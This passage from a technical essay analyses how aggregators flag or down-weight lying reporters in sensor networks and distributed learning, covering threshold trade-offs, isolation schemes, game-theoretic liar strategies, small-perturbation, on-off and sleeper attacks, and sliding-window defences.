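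Weighting can also do better than removal. If every liar scores 0.45, every honest reporter scores 0.90 and τ is 0.40, removal catches nobody and δ is 0, while weighting gives 0.44. If the aggregator raises τ to 0.50, removal catches every liar and δ rises to 1, while weighting still gives 0.44. Removal depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so it works well when the scores form two separate clusters and the aggregator knows where the gap is. Weighting is safer when the aggregator doesn't know where the gap is, because a small error in τ doesn't affect it.

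### What a stricter threshold does

The price of a stricter threshold depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the honest mean is two standard deviations higher. Each FPR then fixes the TPR:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 2),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a fraction of the distribution. At ρ = 0.2, with 16 honest reporters, the trade-off looks like this:

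| FPR | TPR | Influence reduction (δ) | Honest reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 8% | 72% | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.94 | 8.0 |

The 8 percent row matches the rates You and colleagues report, so a gap of two standard deviations fairly describes how well their scorer separates the groups.

δ rises all the way down the table, and it would keep rising beyond it. Reporters just above the threshold are more likely to be adversarial than those with higher scores, so removing them always lowers the adversaries' share of what remains. An aggregator that cared only about δ would end up keeping the single most trusted reporter and ignoring everyone else.

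False flags therefore need a limit. You et al. maximise δ subject to a TPR of at least 0.7 and an FPR of at most 0.1, using no more than three times the baseline compute. On the curve above, a TPR of 0.7 requires an FPR of at least 7 percent, so the aggregator can choose only an FPR from 7 to 10 percent. It would choose 10 percent, where δ is 0.69. The minimum TPR doesn't affect this choice, but it rules out poor scorers. If the two groups are less than about 1.8 standard deviations apart, no threshold meets both conditions.

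The limits work less well in the system they were written for, where the scores serve as weights and the flags are used only to measure detection. If the designer squares every score and τ, the same agents are flagged, so the TPR and FPR don't change. But if attackers score 0.35 and honest agents 0.75 before squaring, δ rises from 0.48 to 0.74. Repeated squaring would eventually put nearly all the weight on a few top scorers, and the cap on the FPR wouldn't prevent this.

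### Choosing the threshold by what errors cost

Statisticians argued for a century about a similar problem, whether to discard a measurement that is far from the rest, before anyone applied it to deliberately false reports. *Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) reports that the astronomer Bessel refused on principle to reject any observation merely for being far from the others. Later writers proposed cut-offs based on how often a rule would reject good data, such as once in a thousand observations. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained why any particular rate was the right one.

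Anscombe suggested thinking of a rejection rule as fire insurance. The premium is the precision lost when all the data are good, and the protection is the reduction in error when some are bad. How much insurance to buy also depends on the danger of fire, which for an aggregator depends largely on ρ. Anscombe considered rejection rates to be of only incidental interest.

At a low false positive rate (FPR), flagging adds little error when nobody is lying and can remove much more when some reporters are. If nobody is lying and the flagging scores are unrelated to the honest reporters' errors, an FPR of 8 percent increases the variance of the estimate by about 9 percent, and an FPR of 50 percent doubles it. With four liars in the running example, flagging at an FPR of 8 percent reduces the mean squared error by about 80 percent.

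The aggregator can choose the τ that minimises its expected loss, which is the squared displacement plus the random error of the honest reports it keeps, averaged over the number of liars it misses. The next table gives the square root of this loss when liars report 0 and honest reports centre on 0.70, assuming the scorer catches each liar independently.

| FPR | Typical error, 4 liars in 20 | Typical error, 1 liar in 20 |
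|---|---|---|
| Nobody flagged | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.102 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 0.073 | 0.032 |
| 8% | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.042 | 0.034 |

Unlike δ, the loss has a minimum, which is at a false positive rate (FPR) of a little over 40 percent with four liars and about 20 percent with one. The best FPR also depends on the gap between the reports. If the four liars report 0.50 instead of 0, it drops to about 15 percent, because an unflagged liar then does less damage.

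Even an FPR as high as 40 percent is tolerable in this example, because honest reports are plentiful and similar, so losing some does little harm. The average from just half of the honest reporters would still have a standard deviation of only 0.035, while a single liar left among all 16 would lower the estimate by 0.041.

This loss counts a wrongly excluded reporter only as a missing number. That might be reasonable for a temperature sensor, but if the network ignores a driver's warnings or a company loses its payments, the loss must also include the harm from each false flag.

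The standard way to include that cost is the Bayesian test, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, set out for deciding whether a radio band is busy. The same rule can decide whether to flag a reporter. Let *C₁* be the cost of flagging an honest reporter and *C₂* the cost of missing an adversarial one. The aggregator should flag a reporter if its score is at least

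(1 − ρ)*C₁* / (ρ*C₂*)

times as likely to come from an adversary as from an honest reporter. At ρ = 0.2 with equal costs, the score must be four times as likely. For the normal scores above, this gives an FPR of 4.5 percent and a TPR of 62 percent. At ρ = 0.05 it must be 19 times as likely, and the rates fall to 0.7 and 32 percent. If ρ is 0.2 but missing a liar costs four times as much as a false flag, they rise to 16 and 84 percent.

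Zhang and colleagues also describe the Neyman-Pearson test, which sets a maximum rate of false alarms and then minimizes the rate of misses. It suits cases where nobody knows the costs or the prior probabilities. The constraints of You and colleagues work in much the same way. The resulting threshold is the same whether 5 or 25 percent of the agents are adversarial, so this approach wastes information when the aggregator knows ρ.

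### How many of the flagged reporters are lying

The adversarial fraction also determines what a flag means. Among 1,000 reporters of whom 200 are adversarial, a TPR of 72 percent and an FPR of 8 percent produce 144 correct flags and 64 false ones, so 69 percent of the flagged reporters are adversarial. If only 50 of the 1,000 are adversarial, there are 36 correct flags and 76 false ones, and the figure drops to 32 percent. In general it is

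ρ × TPR / (ρ × TPR + (1 − ρ) × FPR).

At ρ = 0.1 exactly half of the flagged reporters are adversarial, and at ρ = 0.01 only 8 percent are.

None of this shows up in δ. When ρ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, δ rises slightly, from 0.65 to 0.68, even though most of the flags are now wrong. A threshold that protects an estimate well could therefore be a bad way to decide whom to punish. Raising the FPR from 5 to 8 percent hardly affected δ, but it matters for punishment because, at ρ = 0.05, it lowers the share of flagged reporters who are adversarial from 43 to 32 percent.

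If flags are permanent, repeated testing makes an honest agent more likely to end up flagged. The scorer of You and colleagues looks at ten steps at a time, so a run of 100 steps contains ten separate windows. An honest agent with an independent 8 percent chance of a flag in each window would have a 57 percent chance of at least one flag. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Kassem Kallas, criticises an earlier scheme for permanently ignoring sensors that collected too many points for suspicious behaviour. Under that scheme, an honest sensor with a temporary fault could never return.

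If the tests are independent, requiring two flags before excluding a reporter lowers the false positive rate from 8 percent to 0.64 percent and the true positive rate from 72 to 52 percent. When 5 percent of reporters are adversarial (ρ = 0.05), the adversarial share of those excluded rises from 32 to 81 percent.

However, honest errors may well not be independent from one test to the next. As with the reflected radio signal, an honest sensor in a bad position will repeat its error, so a second flag gives no further evidence that the sensor is adversarial.

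### When only three reporters see the danger

False flags do the most harm when they discard a witness's report, like that of the lone vehicle that had passed an accident. Suppose now that three of the 16 honest vehicles have passed an accident and report 0.90. The other 13 have seen nothing and report 0.10, as do the four adversaries, who want to hide the accident.

The median of the 20 reports is 0.10. An aggregator that flags every agent whose report is more than 0.30 from the median will flag only the three witnesses, for a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 19 percent. Removing them lowers the plain average from 0.22 to 0.10. A trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest reports also gives 0.10. One of Anscombe's rules removes the report furthest from the average, recalculates the average and repeats, which keeps one extreme value from making all the others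 look suspicious. Here it would remove the witnesses one at a time.

If the aggregator records those flags in the vehicles' trust scores, the witnesses will also carry less weight at the next accident.

Going back to the plain average wouldn't help, since it is 0.22, far below the alarm level of 0.60. Even a perfect scorer that removed all four adversaries would raise it only to 0.25. The average stays low because most reporters haven't been there and so aren't very worried.

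Counting warnings is a better approach here. If there are at most four adversaries, any five reporters who warn of an accident must include an honest one. An aggregator that sounded the alarm at five warnings would therefore raise a false alarm only when an honest reporter was mistaken. But three warnings could all come from adversaries, so a rule that sounded the alarm at three would let them cause false alarms at will. No way of combining these 20 numbers can both catch an accident that only three honest reporters warn of and prevent three adversaries from causing a false alarm.

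The aggregator needs other evidence. It could check a roadside camera or ask the next vehicle to look. Three strong, unexplained warnings are at least a reason to check the road before flagging anyone.

It would also help to know which vehicles could have seen the accident. Amjad, Aslam and Zou describe a similar problem in radio networks in *Reputation Aware Collaborative Spectrum Sensing for Mobile Cognitive Radio Networks*. When a low-power transmitter reaches only a small part of the network, they say, existing ways of detecting malicious sensors can't be used. If the aggregator knew that only the three witnesses and one adversary had driven past the accident, it could take the median of those four reports and get 0.90. But this relies on knowing where the vehicles were, because if all four adversaries could falsely claim to have been there, they would outnumber the witnesses.

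### Hard and soft isolation

Kallas's thesis tests how well removal works when adversaries are nearly half of the group. In the main experiment, 100 sensors each send four one-bit reports on which of two states a system is in. An honest sensor is right 80 percent of the time. The 46 adversarial sensors make equally good observations but always report the opposite.

The aggregator first takes a majority vote in each of the four rounds. It then scores every sensor against those provisional verdicts, removes those below a threshold, and takes a new majority vote among the rest. The "hard" score counts the rounds in which a sensor agreed with the verdict. This method came from earlier work, and Kallas compared it with a "soft" score.

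The soft score measures how confident the aggregator can be about what a sensor really observed, given all the reports in that round. It is the absolute value of

log [*P*(observed 0, all reports) / *P*(observed 1, all reports)],

added up over the four rounds. If a sensor reports 1 and most others do too, it probably did observe 1. If the others report 0, it may have observed 0 and lied. A disagreement counts for little when the vote was almost tied, whereas the hard score treats all disagreements alike. To calculate the soft score, the aggregator has to know the adversarial fraction and assume how often adversaries lie.

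With no sensors removed, the majority verdict was wrong 27.5 percent of the time. At their best thresholds, the hard score reduced this to 19.8 percent and the soft score to 13.75 percent, half the original error. Kallas describes the soft score as slightly better at isolating the right sensors, so a small improvement in flagging produced a considerably larger improvement in the decision.

The hard score also shows how misleading flagging rates can be. The errors in the table below are Kallas's simulation results. The other columns follow from the set-up if the vote totals are roughly normally distributed.

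| Agreements needed to stay | TPR | FPR | Influence reduction (δ) | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody removed) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 1% | 0.07 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 11% | 0.29 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 83% | 41% | 0.57 | 19.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 81% | 0.80 | 27.5% |

The strictest threshold removes nearly all the adversaries and has a δ of 0.80, yet its decisions are no better than those of an aggregator that removes no sensors. The remaining sensors all agreed with all four provisional verdicts, so a new vote among them must give the same verdicts, including the wrong ones. Removing only the sensors that always disagreed doesn't change the verdicts either, because it makes each majority larger.

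The middle thresholds help because they can overturn a verdict. Suppose the majority was right in three rounds and wrong in the fourth. Most adversaries will have disagreed with the majority in the first three, so the aggregator removes them, and without their votes the fourth verdict may flip. The error is almost the same whether the aggregator requires two agreements or three, even though requiring three flags nearly four times as many honest sensors. If false flags do any harm, two is clearly the better choice, though one would not conclude this from either δ or the TPR.

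This also limits the removal formula. The formula correctly gives the adversaries' share of the remaining votes, but a low share guarantees a better decision only if the remaining honest reporters are representative. Here the aggregator chose them because they agreed with its earlier verdicts.

Kallas also tested smaller networks of 20 sensors, each wrong 10 percent of the time, in which the aggregator knew exactly how many were adversarial:

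| Adversaries out of 20 | Rounds | Majority vote | Hard isolation | Soft isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 4 | 12.5% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 4 | 27.9% | 18.6% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| 8 | 10 | 12.6% | 0.28% | 0.10% |
| 9 | 10 | 27.9% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

Adding rounds reduces the error more than improving the score does. With eight adversaries, switching from the hard score to the soft one cuts the error by a factor of about three, while going from four rounds to ten cuts it by a factor of about 16 with either score. Kallas cites an earlier radio scheme that also counted disagreements with the majority. It isolated over 95 percent of attackers and almost no honest sensors when attackers made up less than 40 percent of the network. With enough rounds, a good score can therefore catch most adversaries while flagging few honest agents, at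 least when the adversaries lie constantly.

These results depend heavily on knowing the exact number of adversaries. In another version, each of the 20 sensors had an independent 40 percent chance of being adversarial. The average number was still eight, but soft isolation was wrong 20.1 percent of the time over four rounds, compared with 1.6 percent when the exact number was known. This was only slightly better than the majority vote's 23.9 percent. In about a quarter of such networks, at least half of the sensors are adversarial, and the provisional verdicts then tend to flag the honest ones.

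Soft isolation in Kallas's thesis uses a soft score but removes suspects completely. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2017) later describes it as giving suspects less weight. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) shows that an aggregator with some prior information about the adversaries and their behaviour can make better decisions by keeping the suspects' reports than by removing them.

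## How adversaries trade damage against exposure

Most liars considered so far report 0 or the exact opposite of what they see. These crude lies can do great damage but are the easiest to flag. A sensible adversary would do somewhat less damage in order to stay hidden.

Suppose the four liars in the running example stay within 1.5 standard deviations of the honest mean. They can report no lower than 0.55, so they lower the plain average by only 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The estimate is 0.67 and the alarm sounds. To catch these liars, the aggregator would have to flag everyone that far from the mean, which would usually include about two of the 16 honest reporters.

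If the honest reports had a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.10, equally cautious liars could report 0.25. They would lower the average by 0.09, to 0.61, doing three times the damage without standing out any more than before. That average is still just above the alarm level of 0.60, but random error would take it below that level about 43 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the honest reports alone.

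Adversaries therefore hide within honest disagreement. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) explains that when devices with different data train a model together, a robust rule may reject useful updates from unusual devices or accept malicious updates that resemble them.

When the combined estimate is the median, adversaries can hide and still do almost as much damage. In a large group, a report of 0.66 shifts the median as far as a report of 0, and an honest reporter sends 0.66 or less about a third of the time. Adversaries have to choose between damage and concealment only under rules like the plain average, where more extreme reports shift the result further.

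### Why some lies are undetectable

Some displacement is undetectable by any test. As the worst case for the median showed, when a fifth of the agents are liars and the honest standard deviation is 0.10, the liars can make an honest centre of 0.70 look the same as one of 0.636. The bell curves around these two centres overlap by 75 percent, so in either case a quarter of the honest reports, or a fifth of all reports, fall outside the overlap. The liars submit the same number of reports, which is enough to fill in the part of the other curve that is missing.

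The liars also send a fifth of all reports, just enough to fill the gap. When the honest reports centre on 0.70, the liars send the extra low reports that a centre of 0.636 would produce. When the honest reports centre on 0.636, they send the extra high reports that a centre of 0.70 would produce. The full set of reports then has the same distribution in both cases, so the aggregator can't distinguish them, even given ρ and the exact shape of honest error.

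In the 0.70 case, these liars report 0.54 on average, about 1.6 standard deviations below the honest mean, and they lower the plain average by 0.032. The rough figure of 0.03 above was therefore close to the shift liars can cause in a single round with no risk of detection. With an honest standard deviation of 0.30, the indistinguishable centres would be about 0.70 and 0.51 (ignoring the ends of the scale). The alarm level lies between them, so whatever the aggregator does will be wrong in one of the two cases.

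*On the Performance Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors* (Ni, Ding and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker that knows whether there is a danger but can alter reports only to a limited extent. Within that limit, the attacker makes reports look as similar as possible with and without a danger. The paper measures the remaining difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sets how fast the chance of missing a danger shrinks as reports accumulate. Halving the divergence roughly doubles the number of reports the aggregator needs.

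### Small lies in machine learning

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) is an early demonstration of this trade-off in machine learning. Existing defences for jointly trained models relied on the assumption that an attacker had to make large changes to do harm. Baruch and colleagues calculated how far the corrupted computers could move each number while a few honest computers still sent more extreme values.

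In their example, 24 of 50 computers are corrupt. To form a majority of 26, the attackers need two honest computers with values more extreme than their own. Under a normal distribution, this lets them report values up to 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean. That is almost exactly the furthest that liars making up 48 percent of a group can shift its median by any method, so staying in range barely reduces the damage they can do. The attackers can estimate the honest mean and spread from the results their own machines compute before altering them, so they don't need to spy on the other computers.

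With 20 percent of the computers corrupt, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent. A variant didn't hurt accuracy on ordinary images but planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer.

Such small shifts do so much harm because training repeats them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attackers who coordinate across rounds can make training fail even when a rule limits what they can do in each round. Their remedy includes having each computer send a running average of its updates, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues. Averaging reduces the differences among honest computers, which makes harmful updates harder to disguise. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack on this defence that exploits the running average the server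 broadcasts to everyone.

Later tests confirm that variation among honest participants matters, at least against careful attackers. *Giskard* (2026) found that a median stayed competitive with a trimmed mean under Baruch and colleagues' attack until honest participants' data differed severely. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses a similar attack as a stress test, in which each false value is only 0.9 standard deviations from the honest median.

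*TinyGuard* (2026) seems to contradict this, but the attackers in its test reversed their updates, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who try to blend in. Its detector was about as precise when honest data varied extremely (81 percent of flags were correct) as when it varied moderately (80 percent).

Small lies cannot accumulate when there is only one alarm decision. Repetition can even help the aggregator, because it can observe the same reporters over several rounds. A liar who averages 1.6 standard deviations below the honest mean looks ordinary in a single round. Over four rounds, however, the standard deviation of an honest reporter's average is halved if its errors are independent, so the liar's average is more than three of these smaller standard deviations below the mean.

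### The game over P

Abrardo and colleagues turn this contest into a game. Twenty sensors each send a yes or no on a sequence of four or ten states, such as whether a radio band is busy at different times. Honest sensors are wrong 10 percent of the time. Adversarial sensors observe equally well, but flip each report with probability P, so their reports are wrong with probability

0.1 × (1 − P) + 0.9 × P.

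At P = 1 this is 90 percent. An aggregator that has identified such a liar can invert its reports and treat it as another honest sensor. At P = 0.5 the reports are wrong half the time, and there is nothing to recover. (The liars in the running example, who always report 0, are equally useless once identified, but they are much easier to identify.)

If the aggregator can identify the eight adversarial sensors among the 20, adversaries do more harm by flipping their reports at random than by always flipping them. When they always flip, the aggregator can invert their reports and use all 20 sensors, and a majority vote is wrong about 0.0004 percent of the time. When they flip at random, only 12 useful sensors remain and the error is 0.03 percent, about 75 times as high.

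The real aggregator knows neither who the liars are nor which P they use. It picks a guess for P and decides on the whole sequence at once:

1. It lists every possible sequence of states, of which there are 16 for four rounds.
2. For each sequence and each possible set of liars, it calculates how probable the actual reports would be.
3. It averages over the sets of liars and chooses the sequence that makes the reports most probable.

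With eight liars, there are 125,970 possible sets of liars, but reusing partial results cuts the sum for each sequence to about 104 steps.

Deciding the whole sequence jointly lets the aggregator use what it knows about the number of liars. If six sensors always flip their reports, the true sequence implies that those six were nearly always wrong. The reversed sequence would imply that the other 14 were nearly always wrong, which the aggregator can rule out.

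The adversaries choose P and the aggregator chooses its guess, neither knowing the other's choice. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Sometimes this requires a side to choose at random between options. The next table gives the equilibria and the error of soft isolation (the better of the two isolation schemes described earlier) under the attack that raises that error most.

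| Known about the liars | Rounds | Liars' strategy at equilibrium | Soft isolation | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 4 | P = 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 8 | 4 | P = 1 (82% of the time) or 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Exactly 9 | 4 | P = 1 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Fewer than 10 | 4 | P = 1 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Each sensor 40% likely | 4 | P = 1 | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Exactly 6 | 10 | P = 0.5 | 0.014% | 0.012% |
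| Exactly 8 | 10 | P = 0.5 (92% of the time) or 1 | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 9 | 10 | P = 0.5 or 1, equally often | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Fewer than 10 | 10 | P = 1 (60% of the time) or 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Each sensor 40% likely | 10 | P = 1 | 19.0% | 18.7% |

(One of the paper's tables prints the error for eight liars and four rounds as 0.04 percent, but its own payoffs put it at about 0.4.)

Longer sequences make consistent liars easier to identify, which pushes liars towards random flipping. With six liars and ten rounds, if the liars always flipped and the aggregator guessed P correctly, its error would be roughly 0.0004 percent, about the same as with 20 honest sensors. Flipping at random raises the error to 0.012 percent. An aggregator that knew who the liars were and ignored them would still be wrong 0.010 percent of the time, so in this case random flipping does little more damage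 than sending no reports.

Knowing that the liars are a minority greatly reduces the error. When each sensor has an independent 40 percent chance of being adversarial, liars sometimes make up at least half of the group, and their best strategy is still to always flip. The error after four rounds is then 19.2 percent. Ruling out groups with ten or more liars cuts it to 2.1 percent, although the average number of liars is about eight either way. If the number is known to be exactly eight, the error falls to 0.4 percent.

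The joint decision's advantage over isolation varies just as much. With nine liars and ten rounds, its error rate is about 23 times lower. With six liars it is barely better, because liars who flip at random provide no information for it to recover.

A wrong guess about P can greatly increase the error. With six liars and four rounds, an aggregator designed for constant flipping has an error of 0.29 percent instead of 0.04 percent when the liars flip at random. Guessing 0.5 is safe in that case, because liars who then switched to constant flipping would do less harm. With nine liars, however, the same guess raises the error from 5.5 to 9.5 percent.

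The full calculation becomes impractical for long sequences, so in their later work on message passing Abrardo and colleagues used an approximation that requires computation only in proportion to the number of rounds. With nine of 20 sensors adversarial and honest sensors wrong 15 percent of the time, the adversaries' best strategy switched from constant to random flipping at about ten rounds. When each state depended on the one before, the switch came at about 13 rounds. Random flipping helps expose the adversaries because it breaks up the pattern that honest reports would show, whereas constant flipping preserves that pattern in reverse.

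They also point out a weakness in schemes that check whether each sensor's reports have the expected statistics. If danger and safety are equally common, a sensor that always flips its reports will report danger as often as an honest one, so it passes the check, and only comparison with other sensors can reveal it.

The exact numbers depend on a simplified set-up, with two equally likely states and liars who don't know the truth. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of these assumptions matter less than one might expect. In its model of a radio network with changing signal conditions, the best attack didn't require knowing how accurate each sensor was, and the attack's effect depended mainly on the share of adversarial sensors.

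### Choosing when to lie

The liars in this game use the same P in every round. A cleverer liar would lie only when it could change the verdict, and Abrardo and colleagues suggest studying adversaries who attack only the uncertain cases. In the running example, four liars can change the plain average's verdict only when the honest average is between 0.50 and 0.75, so lying in any other round exposes them without changing the result.

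In an on-off attack, an agent alternates unpredictably between good and bad behaviour, rebuilding trust just before it misbehaves again. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this attack as one of the hardest to detect. An opportunistic attacker behaves well when its reputation is low and badly when it is high. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes attacks that exploit the delay before cheating lowers an agent's reputation.

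Trust can come back quickly after an attack. In a simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), an agent reached a trust value of 0.82 after five good tasks, attacked, and was back at 0.80 after four more. The proposed defence gives old behaviour less weight and adds a circuit breaker. The attack triggered the circuit breaker, and trust then recovered slowly.

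A common remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises, as *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends. Honest mistakes limit how harsh the penalty can be. If a correct report adds one point and a wrong one subtracts four, a reporter who is wrong 20 percent of the time keeps the same score on average. A harsher penalty would gradually lower the trust of honest reporters with that error rate. A liar who knows the truth can therefore lie in a fifth of the rounds and look like an average honest reporter. If four liars pick the same rounds, only the overlap between their false reports distinguishes them from honest reporters.

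Filtering out on-off attackers can also make decisions less accurate. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) reports a radio simulation with a 40 percent rate of on-off attacks in which trust management increased both false alarms and missed detections. The filter had removed so many reporters that the decision depended on the base station and the few who remained.

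### Sleepers and long memories

Sleepers are adversaries that behave well for a long time before they attack. *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026) simulated them in a network of 1,000 computers, each of which keeps a changing list of 20 others to contact. To stop adversaries from filling these lists, each computer counts how often it receives each identity and gives less weight to those it has seen too often.

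In one simulation, a fifth of the computers were adversarial and behaved correctly for 10,000 rounds. They then began promoting one another, and their share of the lists jumped from 20 to about 68 percent. The counts were exact, but they gave old and new observations equal weight, so the share stayed above 20 percent for the next 10,000 rounds.

If every identity has a count of *c* when the attack starts, honest identities then arrive λ times per round, and adversarial ones arrive γ times as often, the ratio of their counts after Δ rounds is about

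(*c* + γλΔ) / (*c* + λΔ).

Suppose that after 10,000 quiet rounds, adversarial identities start arriving ten times as often as honest ones. After 100 rounds of attack, their total counts are only 9 percent higher than those of honest identities, and after 1,000 rounds they are less than twice as high. A trust score that averages a reporter's whole history is also slow to reflect a change in behavior.

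Mukam and colleagues' solution halves all the counts whenever the memory fills up, so recent behaviour soon dominates. The network then settled within a few hundred rounds of the attack but did not recover fully. Adversaries kept about 26 percent of the lists when they made up 20 percent of the network, and about 70 percent when they made up 40 percent.

### What a moving threshold can do

Intermittent attacks also defeat the test that Yemini and colleagues use for robots. The test keeps a running sum of trust observations for each sender, and a sender passes if its observations average at least one half. Suppose the observations average 0.6 for honest messages and 0.4 for malicious ones. An agent that attacks in 20 percent of rounds averages 0.56, so it can keep attacking at that rate and pass indefinitely.

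Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. Each agent finds its most trusted neighbour and rejects any neighbour whose running sum is too far below that one. After *t* rounds, the permitted gap is

ξ(*t* + 1)^γ,

where ξ sets its size and γ, which is unrelated to the γ in the previous formula, is between 0.5 and 1. Random differences between honest agents grow roughly as the square root of time, so they eventually stay within the permitted gap. The expected gap between an honest agent and an intermittent attacker grows in proportion to time, so it eventually exceeds the limit. Aydın and colleagues prove that each agent makes only finitely many classification errors, whatever the attack rate.

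"Eventually" can be a long time. With their simulation settings of ξ = 0.15 and γ = 0.7, and the trust averages of 0.6 and 0.4 above, the expected results are:

| Share of rounds with an attack | Rounds before exposure | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 82 | 16 |
| 10% | 830 | 83 |
| 5% | 8,300 | 420 |

The less often an agent attacks, the more attacks it makes before the method exposes it. This might not matter much for robots agreeing on a direction, but a few well-timed attacks may be all an adversary needs against a warning system.

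Aydın and colleagues simulated 10 legitimate and 15 malicious agents. The legitimate agents agreed on a common value in every trial, but that value was further from the correct one when 20 percent of messages showed malicious behaviour than when 80 percent did. At 80 percent, the legitimate agents identified the attackers quickly, and most of the remaining error came from wrongly excluding legitimate agents.

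The proof assumes that each agent's average trust stays constant over time and that observations are independent, so it doesn't cover sleepers. With the same settings, a sleeper that behaved well for 1,000 rounds could then attack in every round for about 100 rounds before its sum fell too far behind. The fixed threshold would allow about 1,000 rounds of attacks. Aydın and colleagues leave attackers who time their attacks strategically to future work.

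### How long a record to keep

The obvious defence against sleepers is a sliding window, which scores reporters only on recent rounds. Its length creates a dilemma. A short window reacts quickly but often misjudges honest reporters, while a long one is accurate but lets a sleeper lie for longer. The following figures use the same averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and a threshold of one half:

| Window (rounds) | Chance of misjudging an honest reporter, at most | Lies before a sleeper falls below the threshold |
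|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 10 |
| 100 | 14% | 50 |
| 230 | 1% | 115 |
| 500 | 0.005% | 250 |

A window of any length also drops old false reports, as the ten-step window of You and colleagues does. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) shows that when a window covers a fixed period, on-off attackers look honest once their bad ratings drop out. The paper proposes a window that grows until it holds a minimum number of ratings, so an attacker can't clear its record just by staying quiet, though it still can by behaving well for long enough.

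The aggregator also has to keep gathering evidence about reporters it distrusts, or it will have nothing recent to judge them by. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tested methods of assigning requests to agents. Two of these methods detected liars almost perfectly because they kept sending some requests to agents with low ratings, and the results provided evidence against the liars.

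The Influence Limiter caps an attacker's total harm without using a time window, but the attacker can still save its influence for when a lie matters most.

A robust average ignores agents' track records, so a sleeper gains no influence by building up a good one. In the running example, the median stays at about 0.67 and the alarm sounds no matter how long the four liars have waited. But if the honest reports had a standard deviation of 0.30, the median would fall to about 0.60, which is the alarm level.
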